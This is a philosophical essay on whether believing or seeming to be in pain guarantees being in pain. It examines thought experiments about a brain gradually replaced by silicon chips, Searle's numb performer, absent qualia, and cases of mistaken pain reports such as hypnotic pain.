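Hawthorne says that only a sceptic would think the bare possibility of a Twin Fred stops the rest of us from knowing what we are feeling. He notes that his imaginary duplicates may be incompatible with the actual laws of nature, and he isn't sure that cases like Twin Fred's are possible at all. A duplicate that could never exist under the actual laws doesn't threaten the claim that rational people are usually right about their pain. It would refute the incorrigibility thesis only as a claim about every possible creature,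 true simply because of what pain is or what "pain" means. The thesis could still be true of people living under the actual laws, who would include RobotPete if surgeons could ever make him.

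## Two cases from Searle: the patient who cannot speak his mind and the numb performer

Joe and the patient with the switch both believe what they say about their headaches, but Searle describes a patient who doesn't believe what he says. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asks you to imagine that your brain is decaying and you are slowly going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. The decay spreads, and the doctors keep adding chips until they have replaced your whole brain.

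### Three ways the surgery could end

Searle describes three possible results of replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips. In the first, your mental life continues exactly as before, because the chips produce experiences as well as the right signals. He allows that this is conceivable, but thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could do everything neurons do.

Alternatively, your mental life might continue while you gradually lose control of your body. You end up completely paralysed, listening to doctors who have decided you are brain dead and want to unplug you.

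Or your experience might shrink while your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice, which you can't control, say that you see a red object. Eventually you have no experience left, and nobody else has noticed.

In a headache version of this last story, the patient's head stops hurting partway through the operations. She is about to say so when she hears her voice tell the surgeon that the pain is still an 8. Outward and judged seeming differ here, because she seems to everyone else to be in pain but believes that she is not. The same is true of the footballer who fakes an injury, except that he controls his performance.

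It doesn't seem to this patient that she is in pain, so she is not a counterexample to the incorrigibility thesis. Her case challenges a different premise of Mandik's argument, that it never stops seeming to the patient that she is in pain as chips replace her neurons. If such a patient is possible, we can't tell from RobotPete's complaints how things seem to RobotPete.

Searle uses these stories to argue that behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mind. Guillain-Barré syndrome can leave real people in the paralysed patient's position, fully conscious but unable to move. Chalmers can accept all of this because organizational invariance concerns systems with the same internal organization, not just the same behaviour. He sets the paralysed patient aside, arguing that chips that leave her unable to move have not preserved her organization.

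Searle nevertheless used Guillain-Barré patients against Chalmers in an exchange that The New York Review of Books published in 1997. He argued that these patients behave just like unconscious people, and so have the same functional organization without being unconscious. In a further reply, Chalmers rightly pointed out that a great deal happens inside a paralysed patient's head that doesn't happen inside an unconscious person's, so the two differ in functional organization.

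### Is there room for a new belief?

The patient who can't control her voice is harder to dismiss. Much depends on how closely her chips match the cells they replace. Searle says only that they duplicate "certain input-output functions of the brain", and he supposes that the regions responsible for consciousness are meanwhile decaying. Perhaps the chips form a separate system that has taken over her voice and limbs, while what is left of her brain thinks its own thoughts. Such a patient could easily know that her headache had gone. But she would not be an isomorph of her former self, because her brain would now contain two conflicting systems.

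In Chalmers's version, each chip does the work of one cell, and he argues that this leaves "no room in the system" for the new belief. The patient's remaining neurons fire just as they would have if the surgeons had never operated, and in that case she would have believed that her head was throbbing. The chips can't produce the new belief either, since Searle's story assumes that they don't produce conscious mental states. So nothing in her head could correspond to her amazement at what her voice is saying. Chalmers can just about imagine a change of material turning an experience of red into one of blue, but he finds it much harder to believe that it could turn a thought about a nice basketball game into the thought that one is stuck in a horror film.

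Searle thought Chalmers was begging the question. He complained in The New York Review of Books that when Chalmers says a patient would "notice" a change in her experience, the word refers to the noticing behaviour of a nonconscious organization. Their dispute is about whether conscious noticing has to match that behaviour. Chalmers replied that he had argued for the match, on the grounds that Searle's alternative requires a bizarre and arbitrary law connecting physical states with what people believe.

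Searle has a different theory of belief. A man who has never heard of H2O can want water without wanting H2O, although whatever he does to get one will also get him the other. Searle concludes that behaviour can't determine which of them somebody wants. He thinks facts about meaning and desire depend on consciousness, so if a zombie said it wanted water but not H2O, there would be no fact about what it meant by either word. On his view, a man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, but only because his brain can produce the conscious thought that it is.

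On this theory, two people can have the same functional organization and different beliefs. Searle could therefore reject a functional account of belief, but Chalmers's point that the patient has no room for new beliefs requires less than that. Searle holds that what happens in a person's neurons is causally sufficient for what she thinks, and he explains our knowledge of other minds by the principle that the same causes have the same effects. The patient's remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the replacement.

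Searle could reply that these neurons are only part of what used to cause her thoughts, and that part of a cause may have a different effect from the whole. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the effect should be an accurate belief about her headache. When a headache stops in the ordinary way, the signals reaching the parts of the brain that the patient thinks with presumably change, but here the chips keep them the same. If she came to believe that the pain had gone, she would be right by luck.

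Searle's theory of belief suggests another outcome, which he doesn't describe. If having a belief requires the ability to produce conscious thoughts, and chips lack that ability, then the patient should lose her beliefs along with her experiences. She would not be amazed or trapped. She would go on complaining, but after enough operations she would neither feel that her head hurt nor have any belief about it. It would then no longer seem to her that she was in pain, whether "seems" refers to feeling or to judging, so Mandik's premise would be false. Unlike Joe, she would not be wildly wrong about her experience.

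However, this story depends on the order of the operations. Suppose the surgeons first replace the few cells that encode the headache, and that this alone stops the pain. The cells she thinks with are all still neurons and receive their usual signals, so they should still be able to produce the conscious thought that her head is throbbing. On Searle's theory, she then believes that it is, and she is wrong. He would have to accept that a rational patient could make this mistake, or side with the neural holists and deny that replacing those few cells would stop the pain.

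### The numb performer

In Searle's best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, he sits in a room and receives cards with Chinese symbols on them. He follows an English manual to choose which cards to send back. People outside conclude that somebody in the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

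Searle's opponents often give the systems reply. They say that Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, along with the manual and the cards, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle responds by imagining that he memorizes the manual and leaves the room. He now runs the program by himself, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Mandik adapts the memorized version to pain. Doctors give Searle drugs that stop him feeling pain but leave him alert. He has memorized a program, and when he sees somebody prod him, he follows the program's instructions and winces or complains accordingly. He can convince any observer that he is suffering, though he feels no pain. If Searle can run the program without being in pain, there seems little reason to think a robot would be in pain just because it ran the same program.

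Mandik compares this with an argument from Leibniz, who imagined shrinking until he could explore a complicated mechanism from within and finding nothing there that explained perception. An explorer inside someone's brain would still observe that person's mind from outside, because the person might be in pain without the explorer being able to tell. Searle is supposed to be in a better position because he runs the program himself and can report what it is like.

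The full argument, in other words than Mandik's, is:

1. If robot pain is possible, then there is some program that would put whoever ran it in pain, simply because they ran it.
2. Searle can run any program without seeming to himself, from the first-person point of view, to be in pain.
3. Anyone who does not seem to themselves to be in pain is not in pain.
4. So Searle could run any program without being in pain as a result.

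And so robot pain is not possible.

The third premise is equivalent to the self-intimation thesis, since if everyone who is in pain seems to themselves to be in pain, then anyone who doesn't seem to themselves to be in pain is not in pain. Pete's case needs the converse, the incorrigibility thesis, which is that everyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain.

The people in these stories differ as follows, if we assume that Searle is right about his own cases and that Joe's pain fades.

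| | Looks to others to be in pain | Believes he or she is in pain | Feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who can't control her voice | yes | no | no |
| Paralysed patient with a headache | no | yes | yes |
| Joe after 99 operations | yes | yes | barely |
| Numb performer | yes | no | no |

Mandik says that the first premise of the Searlean argument obviously follows from the idea of robot pain, but one could believe that RobotPete's head hurts without believing that any program would cause pain in whoever followed it. If RobotPete is in pain, that is because billions of chips affect one another as his neurons used to. The performer uses an ordinary brain to recall and follow instructions, and a program that makes him wince at the right moments need not reproduce the organization of anyone's brain.

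Suppose instead that the program describes every neuron in Pete's brain, and that Searle has somehow memorized it all. He is then like the clerk with the written records, whom Chalmers doesn't expect to share the experiences of the system he runs. Memorizing the records would move the system into the clerk's head. But a host wouldn't have to feel a tapeworm's pain, even if tapeworms could feel pain, and it isn't clear why the clerk would feel the system's headache.

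So Mandik gives up the systems reply too easily when he says that memorizing the program makes the reply seem "impotent". Some readers will find it absurd that Searle's head could contain a headache he doesn't feel. That may be a good reason to doubt that the program could produce a headache at all, but Searle's report that he feels nothing adds little support for that doubt, since defenders of the systems reply would also expect him to report feeling nothing.

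### Pains that nobody notices

Mandik himself objects to the third premise, because if there are unconscious pains, some people are in pain without seeming to themselves to be in pain. He refers readers to David Pereplyotchik's chapter in the same handbook, which surveys the case for such pains.

A common example involves distraction. A woman who has had a headache since breakfast goes to see a film, and for ten minutes she is too absorbed to think about her head. Then the film gets dull and she notices the headache again. Afterwards she says she has had it all day. There are at least three accounts of those ten minutes, and not all of them conflict with self-intimation.

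| During the ten minutes | If "seems" means judging | If "seems" means feeling |
|---|---|---|
| The headache stopped, then came back | no counterexample | no counterexample |
| It went on hurting, but she had no beliefs about it | counterexample | no counterexample |
| It continued without hurting | counterexample | counterexample |

Her remark that she has had the headache all day is weak evidence that it continued, because people also say it has rained all day when there was a dry spell at lunchtime. A friend in the next seat could not settle the matter by asking whether her head hurt, because the question would draw her attention to it.

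The wounded soldiers who told Beecher that they felt no pain provide even less support for unfelt pain. The simpler explanation is that they were badly injured but not in pain, though they may have been too preoccupied to notice it. They protested when a needle was inserted clumsily, but this shows only that they could still feel pain. It would be strange to tell a soldier who had carefully considered his shattered leg that he was in agony without noticing it.

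Searle has a more persuasive example. A man with chronic back pain falls asleep, and a few hours later his back wakes him up. Searle assumes that the man is completely unconscious in between. We could say that the pain stopped when he fell asleep and started again when he woke, or that it lasted all night and was unconscious for part of it. Searle finds the second description at least as natural, and thinks it would be more tempting still if the sleeper moved in ways that protected his back. But he thinks the two descriptions differ only in vocabulary. Everyone can agree that the sleeper felt nothing, and that something in his nervous system could make him feel pain and behave accordingly.

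Searle seems right about the sleeper, and also about the woman at the film if the only dispute is whether her headache stopped or continued without hurting. But whether her head went on hurting while she ignored it is more than a matter of vocabulary, because that would have been ten more minutes of pain, which she might reasonably have preferred to avoid. The protective movements are weak evidence of pain in either case, because nociception can occur without pain.

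*Painfulness, Suffering, and Consciousness* argues that the dispute is about more than vocabulary. It claims that we learn through introspection that pain has an essential quality, and that introspection also leads us to think this quality could in principle exist unconsciously. Even suffering might then be unconscious. This would count against self-intimation without any special theory of what makes a state conscious. But nobody can introspect a pain they are unconscious of, so introspection could at most persuade us that such pains are conceivable. That would refute self-intimation as a claim about every possible creature, but leave open whether human beings ever have such pains.

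Many people think the idea of an unfelt pain makes no sense. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* describes the standard view among philosophers and clinicians, on which pain is essentially mental and typically a kind of conscious experience. It also notes that Sytsma and Reuter, among others, have challenged this view with empirical work on how ordinary people think about pain. Such work is evidence about which description of the sleeping man is better English, not about what he felt.

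Even if the sleeper and the woman at the film have unfelt pains, they are not much like the numb performer. Each has a condition that will hurt once he wakes up or she stops watching, but the performer can examine his shin for as long as he likes and find no pain. On Searle's account, an unconscious pain requires a state of the nervous system that can cause conscious pain, and the story gives no reason to think that the program has put the performer in such a state.

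The argument about the performer could therefore replace the strict self-intimation thesis with the weaker claim that people of sound mind who pay close attention will usually notice if they are in severe pain. Our evidence for this claim comes from people with ordinary brains, but that is less of a problem here than it was with RobotPete, because the performer has an ordinary brain, though a drugged one. Someone who answers that the program's pain might be one the performer could never notice is making the systems reply again.

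### Keeping one thesis without the other

Mandik thinks he has an advantage over Searle because he can affirm incorrigibility and reject self-intimation, but sees no basis for a follower of Searle to do the reverse. He relies on a higher-order theory, on which a pain is conscious if one has a thought that one is in pain. A pain without such a thought is unconscious, so self-intimation is false. On the version Mandik prefers, the thought is enough for conscious pain even if there is no other pain for it to be about, so incorrigibility is true.

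This combination is consistent, but it doesn't answer the argument about the performer. Mandik says at the start of his chapter that he is asking about consciously experienced pain, so discovering that a robot had unconscious pains wouldn't answer his question. On the higher-order theory, everyone who is consciously in pain has the thought that they are in pain, so self-intimation is true of conscious pain. The argument therefore still works if "conscious pain" replaces "pain" throughout, whether or not there are also unconscious pains.

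Mandik considers that his opponent might argue that all pains are conscious, and he leaves that dispute to Pereplyotchik's chapter. But his opponent doesn't need such a general claim, because the argument is about conscious pain.

The reverse combination would be correct, at least where "seeming" to be in pain means judging that one is, if people sometimes misinterpreted other sensations as pain but never overlooked a real pain. Searle already rejects incorrigibility as a general claim about the mind. His example is Sally, who sincerely thinks she loves Jimmy and later realizes it was only infatuation. He attributes such mistakes to self-deception, misinterpretation and inattention.

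Searle doesn't apply this to pain. The people in his examples are mistaken about love, anger, prejudice and politics, and he says that we can't draw the usual distinction between appearance and reality for conscious experiences. If "seems" means feeling, he therefore has reason to accept both theses about conscious pain. He isn't firmly committed to self-intimation for pain in general, since he is willing to say that the sleeping man's back pain lasted all night. Yet in The New York Review of Books he cites the dictionary definition of pain as an unpleasant sensation. These remarks are consistent if he is using "pain" in a wider sense for the sleeper.

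The reverse combination is also plausible only if self-intimation allows exceptions. Searle lists inattention as a source of error, and inattention makes people overlook states they are in. Someone arguing with a referee, for example, can presumably fail to notice an ache. But a follower of Searle could say that attentive people hardly ever miss a severe pain and occasionally report one that isn't there. That position is at least as modest as Mandik's, and it gives enough reason to doubt both that the performer is in pain and that RobotPete's pain follows from his beliefs.

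## Why seeming to be in pain is said to guarantee pain

It sounds odd to say that someone has what feels exactly like a headache but has no headache, although it's fine to say that something feels hot but isn't. Kripke explains this difference in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), where he argues against identifying pain with a brain state. His explanation is the best reason to think the incorrigibility thesis is obvious, at least on one reading of "seems".

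### Heat and the feeling of heat

Heat is the motion of molecules, so a fire is hot even if nobody is there to feel it. There could also be creatures who get our sensation of heat from something else, so that things feel hot to them without being hot. Both cases are possible because we detect and identify heat by a sensation it causes in us, and that sensation is distinct from the heat itself.

Kripke says that we pick out pain directly by how it feels, and that how it feels is essential to it. On his view, if someone's situation is, from her own point of view, just like having a headache, then she has one. He also holds that if her situation is, from her own point of view, just like not having a headache, then she doesn't have one.

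Kripke uses this contrast against the theory that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. If the two are identical, neither could exist without the other, yet it seems that the stimulation could occur without pain. A defender of the theory might reply that molecular motion also seems separable from heat, although it isn't. Kripke answers that when we think we are imagining molecular motion without heat, we are really imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because to imagine C-fibre stimulation that nobody feels as pain is to imagine it without pain.

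Kripke is talking about felt seeming, or what a person's situation is like for her, not what she believes about it. When the footballer sees blood on his sock and believes for a second that his leg hurts, his leg doesn't feel the way a sore leg does, because all he feels there is cold. Kripke's contrast doesn't rule out such mistaken beliefs.

Kripke's argument is also only partly useful to Mandik, because it supports the step from feeling pain to being in pain but not the step from having RobotPete's chips to feeling pain. Kripke imagines God creating the world. Once God has made the molecules move, there is heat, and he only has to make creatures who can feel it. But once God has made creatures with stimulated C-fibres, it seems that he must still make them feel the stimulation as pain, and not as a tickle or as nothing. One could say the same about the chips. Chalmers can accept this,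 since he thinks that laws of nature, not logic, connect organization with experience.

A few philosophers would dispute even the inference from feeling pain to being in pain. *Bad by Nature* treats pains as bodily episodes and distinguishes pain from suffering to explain away the apparent impossibility of being wrong about whether one is in pain.

### From feeling to belief

It is tempting to extend Kripke's point from feelings to beliefs. Langland-Hassan sets out an argument that does so, which in other words runs:

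1. Anyone who believes they are in pain has the appearance of pain.
2. Anyone who has the appearance of pain is in pain.

And so anyone who believes they are in pain is right.

If "appearance" means a sensation, the second premise is Kripke's point. But the first premise is then that believing one is in pain guarantees the sensation, which is what the argument was meant to prove. If "appearance" means a belief, the first premise is trivially true and the second is the conclusion itself. Langland-Hassan therefore denies that the lack of a gap between appearance and reality can support the thesis about beliefs.

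Mandik's argument has a similar problem. He relies on the word "seems" in both his claim about Pete's operations and the incorrigibility thesis, but no single meaning of the word makes both easy to defend.

| Meaning of "seems" | Does it still seem to Pete that he is in pain? | Does seeming guarantee pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Only if his experience survives, which is the point in dispute | Yes, almost by definition |
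| Judging | Yes, if judging is a matter of organization | Only if nobody can wrongly believe they are in pain |

If "seems" means "feels", a sceptic can accept the incorrigibility thesis and keep her position by denying that it still feels to RobotPete as if his head hurts.

If "seems" means judging, the sceptic can admit that it still seems to RobotPete that he is in pain, and ask why he should be right. Mandik could answer that anything capable of judging that it is in pain is right whenever it does so. But that thesis would apply directly to a newly built robot, so the argument would not need Pete's surgery. The surgery might help to show that a machine can make the judgement, since Pete learned what pain was before he had any chips, but it would not help to show that the judgement is true.

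The weaker claim, that people of sound mind are usually right about what they feel, is also about judgement. To apply either claim to RobotPete, Mandik needs a reason to expect judgement and feeling to occur together in silicon as they do in neurons.

### Imitation pain

Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, gives one reason to think that seeming to be in pain guarantees pain. He was answering Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who had suggested that a state might have all the causes and effects of pain without feeling like anything. Block later called such a state "ersatz pain", or imitation pain. Somebody with an imitation headache would hold his head, ask for aspirin, and believe both that he had a headache and that it felt a particular way that he disliked.

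Shoemaker asks how anyone could detect imitation pain. The man himself couldn't, because whenever he introspected he would conclude that he was in pain. Other people couldn't tell from his behaviour. A scan might show that his brain differed from everyone else's, but this would be informative only if the rest of us knew that our own pains were genuine. Our evidence for that is our behaviour and introspection, and he has the same evidence.

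Shoemaker argues that if imitation pain were possible, the feel of a pain would make no difference to what the pain causes. He assumes that we can know about a thing only through its effects, so nobody could know that their own pains felt like anything. It would then be reasonable to deny that pain must have a feel, since nobody could ever detect it. But people obviously know how their pains feel. Shoemaker concludes that imitation pain is logically impossible, which is a stronger claim than Chalmers makes for organizational invariance.

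In reply, *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (Block 1980) describes a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head with a little man inside. Nerves from the sense organs run to a bank of lights, and buttons on a console activate the nerves that move the body. A huge table on the wall lists what you would do, and what state you would go into next, for any state and input. The man has written the current state, 1,975, on a blackboard. He recognizes the pattern of lights as input 342 and finds the box in row 342, column 1,975. He presses the buttons listed there, changes the number on the blackboard to 7,651, and looks at the lights again.

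If you have a headache and call for aspirin, the body calls for aspirin too. The man at the console needn't have a headache, and Block asks why we should think the whole system has one. He doesn't think the example should convince anyone that imitation pain is possible, because intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He adds that the system seems to lack thoughts as well as feelings. If it has no thoughts, it doesn't believe that its head hurts, so it isn't a counterexample to the incorrigibility thesis on either reading of "seems".

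Block wants the example to show that a believer in imitation pain need not say much about the rest of us. The believer need only say that some other state, perhaps in a very different creature, could have the effects of pain without the feel. Shoemaker takes the believer to be saying that your own headache could lose its feel and go on having the same effects, which would make the feel like the colour of the wires in a computer that nobody can open.

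Block compares the feel of pain to the fluid in a hydraulic computer. An electronic computer could do everything the hydraulic one does without any fluid, but the hydraulic computer would still stop working if somebody drained it. Similarly, the feel of your headache may be what causes you to believe that your head hurts, even if something else would cause that belief in another creature. If so, you can know about your headache through its feel, and Shoemaker's argument fails.

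Shoemaker could close the gap in his argument by assuming that pain is nothing more than a state with a certain causal role. A headache and its imitation would then be the same state, so if one could lack the feel of pain, the other could too. But Block points out that this assumption is functionalism, the view Shoemaker was trying to defend.

Shoemaker answered in 1981 with *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, where he remarks that the dispute goes far beyond whether his one argument succeeds. A point he made in 1975 still has force against Block. If behaviour and introspection are good enough evidence that you are in pain, it is hard to see why exactly the same evidence isn't good enough for the man with the imitation headache.

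Block could say that the same evidence may give knowledge to one person and mislead another. Suppose two people have thermometers that look the same and both read 20 degrees, but one is stuck. The person with the working thermometer still knows the temperature. She could check it with another thermometer, whereas nobody has a second way to check for a headache. That makes imitation pain harder to rule out than a stuck thermometer, but it doesn't stop a person with a real headache from knowing she has one.

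I think Block wins this exchange, but his reply creates a problem for defenders of the incorrigibility thesis. If imitation pain is possible, someone who has it and believes he is in pain is wrong. Our beliefs about our own pains might still be reliable, because in us the feel causes the belief, but that wouldn't make RobotPete's beliefs reliable. If engineers converted a hydraulic computer to electricity one component at a time, it would give the same answers throughout, but by the end it would contain no fluid. A sceptic thinks the surgeons similarly preserved Pete's responses but removed the feel of pain.

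If Shoemaker is right, Mandik doesn't need the incorrigibility thesis, because RobotPete is in a state that does everything his old headache did, and such a state must feel like something. It might not feel like a headache, because Shoemaker allows that functionally identical states can feel different, though he finds this much more doubtful for pain than for colour. His argument would also allow for ordinary mistakes, because it applies only to states with all the causes and effects of pain, and the coldness in the footballer's leg lacks some of them.

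### Beliefs that contain an experience

Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, describes a kind of belief that includes an experience as a part. If seeming to oneself to be in pain requires a belief of this kind, Mandik may not have to choose between judging and feeling.

Chalmers begins with Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every relevant physical fact about colour vision but has never seen any colours. When she sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. She could already think of this experience as the one that red things usually cause in people. Now that she is having it, she can also think of it as "this quality", whatever it turns out to be. Chalmers argues that she gains a further concept, which captures the quality itself. She forms this concept by attending to her experience, and the experience partly determines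 the concept's content.

A patient can do the same with a headache. She attends to the throbbing, forms a concept of feeling like that, and judges that her present experience feels like that. Chalmers calls such a judgement a direct phenomenal belief. It cannot be false, because the experience it is about also determines its content. If she had attended to an itch instead, she would have formed a different concept and had a true belief about the itch.

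This guarantee covers very little. The footballer can attend to the coldness in his leg and correctly believe that it feels like that. If he also believes that feeling like that is being in pain, he is classifying his experience, and he can do so wrongly. Anyone who thinks "I am in pain" is normally classifying their experience in this way.

Joe can likewise be right about how a headache feels but wrong in how he rates it. After 50 operations, when his pain has faded from 8 to 4, he can attend to it and form the true belief "It feels like this." He is still wrong to call it an 8, because a rating compares this headache with others. The mistaken rating is the error that Chalmers's fading qualia argument requires.

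Langland-Hassan finds a similar limit in theories on which the concept of pain contains a faint pain. On such a theory, nobody could think about being in pain without having some. But the thought "I am not in pain" would then always be false, and people can evidently read about headaches without being in pain. At most, one special concept of pain contains pain, and only beliefs that use it are infallible.

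It is logically possible for a functional isomorph to have different direct phenomenal beliefs from the original. Chalmers imagines Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally just like Mary but has the experience we call seeing green when she looks at a tomato. Both women announce that they now know what it is like to see red, but they have learned different things. Their beliefs about their experience therefore don't depend on their organization alone. Chalmers acknowledges at the outset that his discussion may not be for readers who think that facts about experience follow logically from physical and functional facts. Those readers will say that the story makes no sense.

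Chalmers thinks some beliefs don't require experience. In *Self-Ascription Without Qualia*, he considers Zombie Dave, a physical replica of himself with no experiences. If asked, Zombie Dave would say that his car was in the driveway, and Chalmers thinks he would believe it. But Zombie Dave could not have a direct belief about a headache, because he would have no headache to attend to.

RobotPete can say his head feels like *that*. If organizational invariance is a law of nature, he means the same as Pete did, because he has the same headache. But we have to know that he has the headache before we can credit him with a direct belief about it. So a direct belief is infallible for the same reason as felt seeming, and just as unhelpful to Mandik.

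### Making the belief part of the pain

One can also try to argue that pain depends on what people believe, instead of looking for a special kind of belief. Langland-Hassan thinks the best case for the incorrigibility thesis takes this form. Two people move their hands towards a fire, and at each moment their sensations are identical. At some point one of them judges that it hurts, while the other still finds it pleasantly warm. It seems natural to say that both are right, so one is in pain and the other isn't. If so, perhaps a sensation becomes a pain only when the person who has it judges it unpleasant.

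People have aches that they never stop to assess, so a defender of this view may prefer to say that a sensation is a pain if the person who has it would judge it unpleasant if they paid attention to it. The defender would also have to count nausea as a kind of pain, which Langland-Hassan finds tolerable. But he does not think the case for the view is conclusive. If someone judged that they were in an unpleasant state but had neither an unusual sensation nor any distress, we could reasonably say that they were mistaken.

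Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, argues for a closer connection. He starts from Descartes, who could not be wrong in thinking that he was thinking, because the thought was itself the fact that made it true. Goldstick claims that the thought that one is in pain can be like this, but only for some of the related senses that "pain" has in ordinary language, and only when the belief is immediate. He excludes beliefs that people reason their way to, such as that of a wounded soldier who feels fine until a doctor persuades him that he must be in pain.

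The argument has four steps:

1. A pain is a sensation that seems to be somewhere in the body, together with a desire that things be different there.
2. A desire for something is a state that disposes a person to bring it about, unless a stronger desire gets in the way.
3. Someone who believes that she has a desire for relief is also disposed to seek relief, even if the belief is ill-founded.
4. So her belief is itself a desire for relief, and having an immediate sense that her ankle hurts can amount to being in pain there.

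The move to the fourth step is doubtful. Believing that it is raining disposes people to take an umbrella, but only because they also want to stay dry. Similarly, someone who believes that she wants relief may seek it only because she generally wants to get what she wants. In that case her belief works together with a desire but is not itself a desire. Goldstick knows that philosophers usually give belief and desire different roles, and he asks why a single state could not play both. Perhaps it could, but infallibility requires that an immediate belief that one is in pain always plays both.

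Beliefs about other desires don't appear to work this way. Some people believe for years that they want to learn German without ever opening a textbook. Goldstick could say that they do want to but want other things more. It is at least as plausible that they never really wanted to, as some of them will later say. Goldstick accepts that people can fall out of love without realizing it. This doesn't contradict his view, because love is more than a desire. But if someone can wrongly believe that he still loves a person, it is hard to see why he couldn't make the same mistake about a desire.

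Even if the argument works, it establishes only the desire, not the sensation. This may not matter in the footballer's case, since he has a cold sensation in his leg and, for a second, wants to be rid of it. Goldstick could say that he is briefly in pain. But suppose an anaesthetic has made the leg completely numb, and the sight of the blood makes him believe at once that the leg hurts. He may want relief, but he has no sensation in the leg to be relieved of. Either pain requires a sensation and his belief is false, or he is in pain although he feels nothing.

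Goldstick also defends self-intimation by arguing that a language could reserve the word "pain" for states that people are aware of. Timothy Williamson has argued that being in pain doesn't guarantee knowing it, because in borderline cases a person either is or isn't in pain but can fail to know which. Goldstick replies that "pain" is vague, and that for any sufficiently precise sense of the word, speakers could agree to count only the known cases as pain. Such an agreement might be possible, but it would not change how anyone feels. The footballer's hip would ache just as much while he argued with the referee, whether or not English speakers counted the ache as pain.

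Goldstick's senses of "pain" would not help Mandik much either. Goldstick takes beliefs and desires to be dispositions, or whatever gives rise to dispositions, so RobotPete's chips preserve his beliefs and desires if they preserve his dispositions. RobotPete would then be in pain in Goldstick's sense, and so would any robot from the factory that was disposed to seek relief in the same way. A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that RobotPete or the factory robot feels pain.

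## People who appear to be wrong about their own pain

If "seems" refers to judgement, one person who sincerely believes she is in pain but isn't is enough to refute the incorrigibility thesis. Philosophers have suggested several candidates, some from clinics and laboratories and some imagined. It is hard to check that such a person isn't in pain, because the usual way to find out is to ask her, and she will say that she is.

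Langland-Hassan calls this kind of mistake a false positive and gives a general reason to expect it. A belief about a pain is distinct from the pain itself, so it is hard to see why one could never occur without the other. This makes mistakes about pain seem possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has made one.

### The drill and the ice

A dentist numbs the nerve in a patient's tooth and starts to drill. The patient feels the vibration, is frightened, and cries out that it hurts. The philosopher David Rosenthal uses a case like this to support his higher-order theory of consciousness. In Langland-Hassan's version, the dentist has removed any nerve the drill might hit. He offers it as an illustration and cites no actual patient, so it is best treated as a plausible hypothetical.

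On the obvious reading, the patient has mistaken fear and vibration for pain. A real dentist would first suspect that the injection hadn't worked, in which case the pain would be ordinary. Removing the nerve rules out that explanation, but the patient could still be in pain, because the brain can produce pain without a signal from the part that hurts, as it does after some strokes. Perhaps her fear makes her tooth hurt. Langland-Hassan mentions the case as one in which believing that one is in pain might cause pain.

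Suppose the dentist stops, explains that the tooth has no nerve, and starts again. The patient now says she feels only the vibration. The explanation may have corrected her false belief that she was in pain, or it may have calmed her and so removed a real pain that her fear had been causing. She would say the same thing in either case. Asking her whether the tooth hurt earlier won't help much, because the explanation may also affect how she remembers it.

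In a more useful story, students blindfold a newcomer to their fraternity, tell him they are about to brand him with a hot iron, and press ice against his back. He screams that it burns, but a moment later he realizes that it is only cold. This too is a philosopher's story, not a case report, and it exists in several versions.

The ice is still on his back when he realizes what it is, so he can still examine the sensation. If he says that it has felt the same throughout and that he took it for something else, he was probably mistaken about being in pain. If he says that a burning feeling gave way to a cold one, perhaps his expectation made his back hurt for a moment. We would still depend on his memory, but only of the last second or two.

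One objection is that ice on bare skin can hurt. If it did, the initiate was right that he was in pain and wrong only about the kind of pain. Langland-Hassan takes the incorrigibility thesis in its most plausible form, which is about whether someone is in pain at all. He adds that mistakes about the kind of pain may still count against the thesis. If someone can mistake a throbbing pain for a burning one, perhaps someone else can mistake an intense itch for a sharp pain. But the initiate is a clear counterexample only if the ice felt cold and didn't hurt.

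It is also possible that he screams before he believes anything, as people do when a door slams behind them. But if he has time to think "they've really done it, they've burned me", it is hard to deny that he believes he is in pain. After a second, he corrects this belief by paying attention to what he feels. His case therefore counts against the incorrigibility thesis, but it is fairly good evidence for the weaker claim that people of sound mind are usually right about what they feel.

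### Pain produced by suggestion

A hypnotist can get people to report pain when nothing is hurting them. In *Cerebral activation during hypnotically induced and imagined pain*, Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues (2004) compared participants' responses to a physically painful stimulus, to a hypnotic suggestion of pain without a painful stimulus, and to simply imagining pain.

*Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*, a summary of this research by Hypnosis and Suggestion, reports that physical and hypnotic pain both came with significant activity in brain areas associated with pain, including the thalamus, insula and anterior cingulate cortex. Imagining pain produced very little activity in these areas. The primary somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body, was active only in the hypnotic condition. Raij and colleagues reported similar results in 2005.

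The Scientist's *Approaching Pain's Layers through Hypnosis* reports that hypnotized people can be "convinced that they're feeling pain" without any stimulus. *Hypnosis and Suggestion* concludes that they do experience pain. They are counterexamples to the incorrigibility thesis only if they were convinced but felt no pain, because otherwise their belief was true.

The imagined condition makes the second description more likely. If the participants had merely pictured a pain and mistaken it for a real one, their brain activity would probably have been closer to what it was during imagining. This isn't conclusive, because some of the activity might come from believing they were in pain rather than from feeling it. But people who say they hurt, and whose brains show much of the activity that a painful stimulus produces, are probably in pain.

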